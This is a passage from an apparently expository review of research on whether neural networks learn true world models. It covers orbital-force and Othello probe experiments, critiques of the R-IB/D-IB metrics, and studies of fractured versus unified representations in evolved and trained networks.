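To find out what law the network had learned instead, they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in about 9,000 other systems. They then applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits given numbers, to its predictions. They repeated the search on five random samples of predictions. The correct formula is $F \propto m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them.

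| Sample | Formula recovered for the force |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)} + 1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r + m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

From the oracle's predictions, the same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The formulas show that it didn't learn Newton's law, but it looks to me more as if no short formula fitted its predictions and the search returned whatever suited each sample. All five samples come from the predictions of one fine-tuned network. Formulas 2, 3 and 5 leave out the distance, and because each is the cosine of a number between −1 and 1, they only allow the force to vary between 0.54 and 1, even though the planets' masses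 alone vary by a factor of up to 10,000 in the simulated systems.

The test of the force's strength was also harder for the network than for the oracle. A light planet's path around a heavy star does not depend on the planet's own mass, because

$$a = \frac{F}{m_1} = \frac{G m_2}{r^2}.$$

The network therefore can't infer $m_1$ from the positions, even though the force depends on $m_1$. The oracle received the masses directly. Vafa and colleagues tried to compensate by adding two labelled points from every test system to the fine-tuning data, but to use them the network would have had to store them and match them to the right system.

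The test on our own solar system avoids this problem because the researchers scaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit had magnitude 1, so the network's failure there is better evidence. The researchers also trained a second network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both bodies visibly move. The formula for this network was $F \propto m_1 e^{-r}$, which decreases with distance, as it should, but is still wrong.

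A smaller experiment tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three general-purpose language models from 2025. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor. The experiment covered only five solar systems, and newer models may do better. These models certainly had Newton's law in their training text, so the experiment tests whether they recognize when to apply it.

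### Rows of positions and Othello

On the walker task, five network designs always made legal predictions, and they scored high on the probe when the row had few positions. Their scores fell as the number of positions increased to five, and the transformer did worst, with an R-IB of 0.48 and a D-IB of 0.68.

For Othello, the state is the whole board. The networks learned from 20 million games, and at least 99% of their top predictions were legal moves. Vafa and colleagues also ran the probe on null models, which started from random weights. The table shows each score without and with pretraining on Othello games. The last column gives the percent accuracy in predicting whether the board has more black or more white discs, a new task with a practical meaning.

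| Network | R-IB | D-IB | Accuracy on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 | 75.5 → 79.2 |
| LSTM | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 | 78.6 → 90.1 |
| Transformer | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 | 75.4 → 95.6 |
| Mamba | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 | 81.6 → 93.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 | 82.1 → 97.0 |

Pretraining on 20 million games did not improve the transformer's R-IB score and worsened its D-IB score, so the probe detected no benefit. Yet pretraining raised accuracy on the new task, a question about the board, by 20 points. The transformer had therefore learned something useful for that task that the probe did not detect.

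Vafa and colleagues combine the two measures into the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and compare it with accuracy on three new tasks. They report correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, without signs, and conclude that networks with better scores transfer better. This claim gives the probe its practical value. But recalculating the correlations from the published scores of all ten networks gives the same sizes with negative signs, so accuracy tended to be lower where the ratio was higher.

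The RNN without pretraining has a large influence on these figures. Its predictions are close to random, so its D-IB is 0.99 and its ratio is about 23, while no other network's ratio exceeds 5. Without this network, the correlations are about −0.55, −0.49 and −0.43. The strongest one shrinks by more than half, but all three stay negative. R-IB by itself rises with accuracy, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.77, so part of the claim may hold. Ten networks are too few to be confident in either result.

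D-IB may penalize a learner for sensibly expecting similar boards to have similar labels. The probe treats two boards that differ by one disc as different states and labels each with a separate coin toss, so this expectation lowers the learner's score, although it helps with most questions anyone would ask about a board.

Many different boards allow the same next moves, and pretraining only rewards a network for predicting moves. Vafa and colleagues therefore calculated D-IB separately for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. The transformer scored 0.46 on pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 on pairs with different ones, and all the other networks showed a gap in the same direction. When they fine-tuned networks to output the board, the predicted board was often wrong but still had the right set of legal moves. The networks seem to extrapolate partly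 based on which next moves are legal, though the transformer's score of 0.46 means that it didn't ignore the rest of the board.

### Readable but not relied on

These results are compatible with the Othello probes described earlier, which read the board from a transformer's activations with up to 99.6% accuracy, and with the interventions that changed its moves. A board probe trains on a great many positions, enough to find the right direction in the activations even if its signal is weak, whereas a network fine-tuned on 100 examples learns whichever features are easiest to learn.

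Take a layer with two activations, $3t$ and $s$, where $t = \pm 1$ records an object's location and $s = \pm 1$ its shape. The new task is to predict the shape, but in the few examples available, shape and location always agree. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from weights of zero, ends at the prediction

$$\hat y = 0.3 \times 3t + 0.1 \times s = 0.9t + 0.1s.$$

This is exactly right on every example. On a new object with $s = 1$ and $t = -1$, it wrongly gives −0.8. A probe trained on many objects whose shape and location vary independently would learn $\hat y = s$ and be right every time. The shape can be read perfectly from this layer, but the fine-tuned network hardly uses it.

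Vafa and colleagues also point out that a probe's accuracy depends on how the researcher describes the state. For example, a linear probe failed when the state was described as "black or white" but succeeded with "mine or yours". Such redescriptions don't affect R-IB and D-IB, which depend only on which inputs share a state. That advantage disappears in the orbital experiment, where the new tasks were linear functions of particular coordinates. A network that represented each orbit by the size and shape of its ellipse could contain much the same information as those coordinates, but the functions could still be hard for it to learn.

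### Fine-tuning, tokens and context

The amount of fine-tuning data affects the scores. With 10 examples, the Othello transformer had an R-IB of 0.86 and a D-IB of 0.36. With 500 examples, the R-IB fell to 0.58 and the D-IB rose to 0.85. No setting that Vafa and colleagues tried gave high values of both, which supports their general conclusion. But a single pair of scores is hard to interpret unless the comparison networks were fine-tuned in the same way.

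In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the orbital result to the network's design. Each of the 7,000 bins starts with its own random vector, so the network starts with no information about which bins are close together in space. When they fitted a linear probe for position to the vectors in Vafa and colleagues' trained network, the $R^2$ was only 0.86. A network with a distorted representation of space can't calculate distances well, so it can hardly calculate a force that depends on distance.

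In small experiments on simple oscillations, they found that the error of the map followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33},$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $V$ the number of bins. By this formula, ten times as many bins need about 14 times as much data for an equally good map. The improvement slowed at large $D$, so more data alone may not solve the problem.

Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on exact coordinates instead of bins, and added some noise to the inputs to make long forecasts stable. They varied how many past positions the network could see, and used linear probes to look for two kinds of variable. The table gives approximate values of $R^2$.

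| Past positions visible | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

They call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian, after Kepler's discovery that planets move in ellipses. The Keplerian network made better long forecasts. This result is a fair objection to using Newtonian mechanics as the only candidate structure. A network that fits ellipses has learned a real regularity of orbits, though not the one that would help it predict forces.

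Their claim that the first network discovered Newton's forces is weaker. For a short time step $\Delta t$,

$$r(t + \Delta t) \approx 2r(t) - r(t - \Delta t) + (\Delta t)^2\, a(t),$$

where $a$ is the acceleration, which here equals the force per unit of mass. A network that sees only two positions has to work out the last term in some form to predict well. As with SciNet's planetary angles, the design did much to determine which variable would appear. And Liu and colleagues show only that force is readable. They acknowledge relying on linear probes, which leaves open whether the network would use the force to learn a new task.

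Christou, Kar and colleagues come closer to testing that in *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026). They trained several versions of an orbit-predicting transformer on pairs of bodies, then fine-tuned each one on 25 force labels per orbit. They scored the predicted force directions by cosine similarity, where 1 is perfect. The plain version averaged 0.34 over 16 test cases. Another version used positions relative to the star and was also trained to predict how its own representation of a body would change. It averaged 0.54. Without further fine-tuning, it also did better than the plain version on orbits with a different shape (0.51 against 0.31) and on orbits around stars of twice the mass (0.41 against 0.27).

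So the failure depends partly on how one trains the network, but it doesn't go away. The force points toward the star, so its direction is easy to work out from the positions, and 0.54 is still poor. These figures come from a single pretraining run per version. The version with the most accurate ordinary forecasts wasn't the best at learning forces, which is consistent with Vafa and colleagues' view that forecasting accuracy is a poor guide to transfer.

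### The same output from different organization

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) hypothesizes that good performance may not carry over to new tasks because ordinary training tends to produce *fractured entangled representations*. In a fractured representation, the network handles one concept, such as addition, with several disconnected mechanisms, such as one for adding pencils and another for adding chickens. In an entangled representation, mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other. The opposite is a *unified factored representation*, with one mechanism per concept and little interference.

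Their evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the center, and outputs a color. The pixels are the only inputs, so plotting a hidden unit's activation at every pixel shows everything the unit does.

Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the pictures they liked from a set of 15 and the software produced mutated versions of the networks behind them. There was no target picture. Over many generations of choices by different people, one line of networks came to produce a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then used gradient descent to train a network of the same design from random weights, and it reproduced the skull almost perfectly.

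In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained copy, the hidden units show irregular patches, and symmetry appears only in the output.

Changing one weight at a time also affected the two networks differently. In the evolved network, changing some weights opened the mouth or closed one eye while the picture remained a skull, whereas every change in the copy distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple, where a single weight in the evolved network swung the stem.

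Kumar and colleagues checked whether the copy has equally tidy features along directions that combine several units. They looked at its principal components and changed its weights in random directions, and the copy still appeared disorganized. Networks with the common $\max(0,z)$ activation function gave the same result.

This shows that one can't tell how a network is organized internally from its output, even by checking every possible input. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes this gap between output and organization in causal terms, as two representations that are equivalent on observed data but differ under intervention.

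The comparison is much weaker evidence that gradient descent is at fault. Picbreeder's visitors chose among mutated pictures, generation after generation, so networks whose mutations produced sensible variations had an advantage. Changing the weights measures that same property. The copy was trained only to match the pixels of one picture, so nothing in its training favored the property. Kumar and colleagues also suspect that the fixed goal matters more than the algorithm, citing earlier work in which evolution toward a fixed target picture produced bloated networks too.

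### From small pictures to large models

A language model can't be trained on every possible input, so it benefits from mechanisms that work in many contexts. This could make its representations differ from those of the skull network, which had no new inputs to generalize to. Gradient descent can also unify mechanisms that were separate at first, as when the modular-addition transformer replaced memorized answers with one algorithm. Kumar and colleagues ask whether training on many skulls would make a network represent their symmetry, but they leave the experiment to others.

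Their evidence about large models is mostly behavioral. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers, but not chickens, ducks and geese. A 2025 version of GPT-4o could replace chosen numbers in a list but not chosen words in a sentence, and could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. They tried each of these only about three times. The failures fit the hypothesis, but they also fit simpler explanations. For example, the model may have one procedure for adding a thumb and not be very good at drawing apes' hands.

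GPT-4, a later model, answered the animal version correctly, but Kumar and colleagues say that it may have unified its arithmetic or may just have covered more cases with separate mechanisms. That is reasonable, but it means that correct answers like this can't count against the hypothesis. Testing it requires looking inside the model, for instance by checking whether an intervention that disrupts adding pencils also disrupts adding chickens.

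Two follow-ups also use Picbreeder. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) returns to the butterfly and its trained copy. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compares evolved networks with copies that produce the same pictures, and reports that the evolved networks better retain what they have learned when they learn something new. This comparison is the right kind of test because it connects a network's organization to later learning. It provides evidence about whether such organization is useful, but not about how much of it large models already have.
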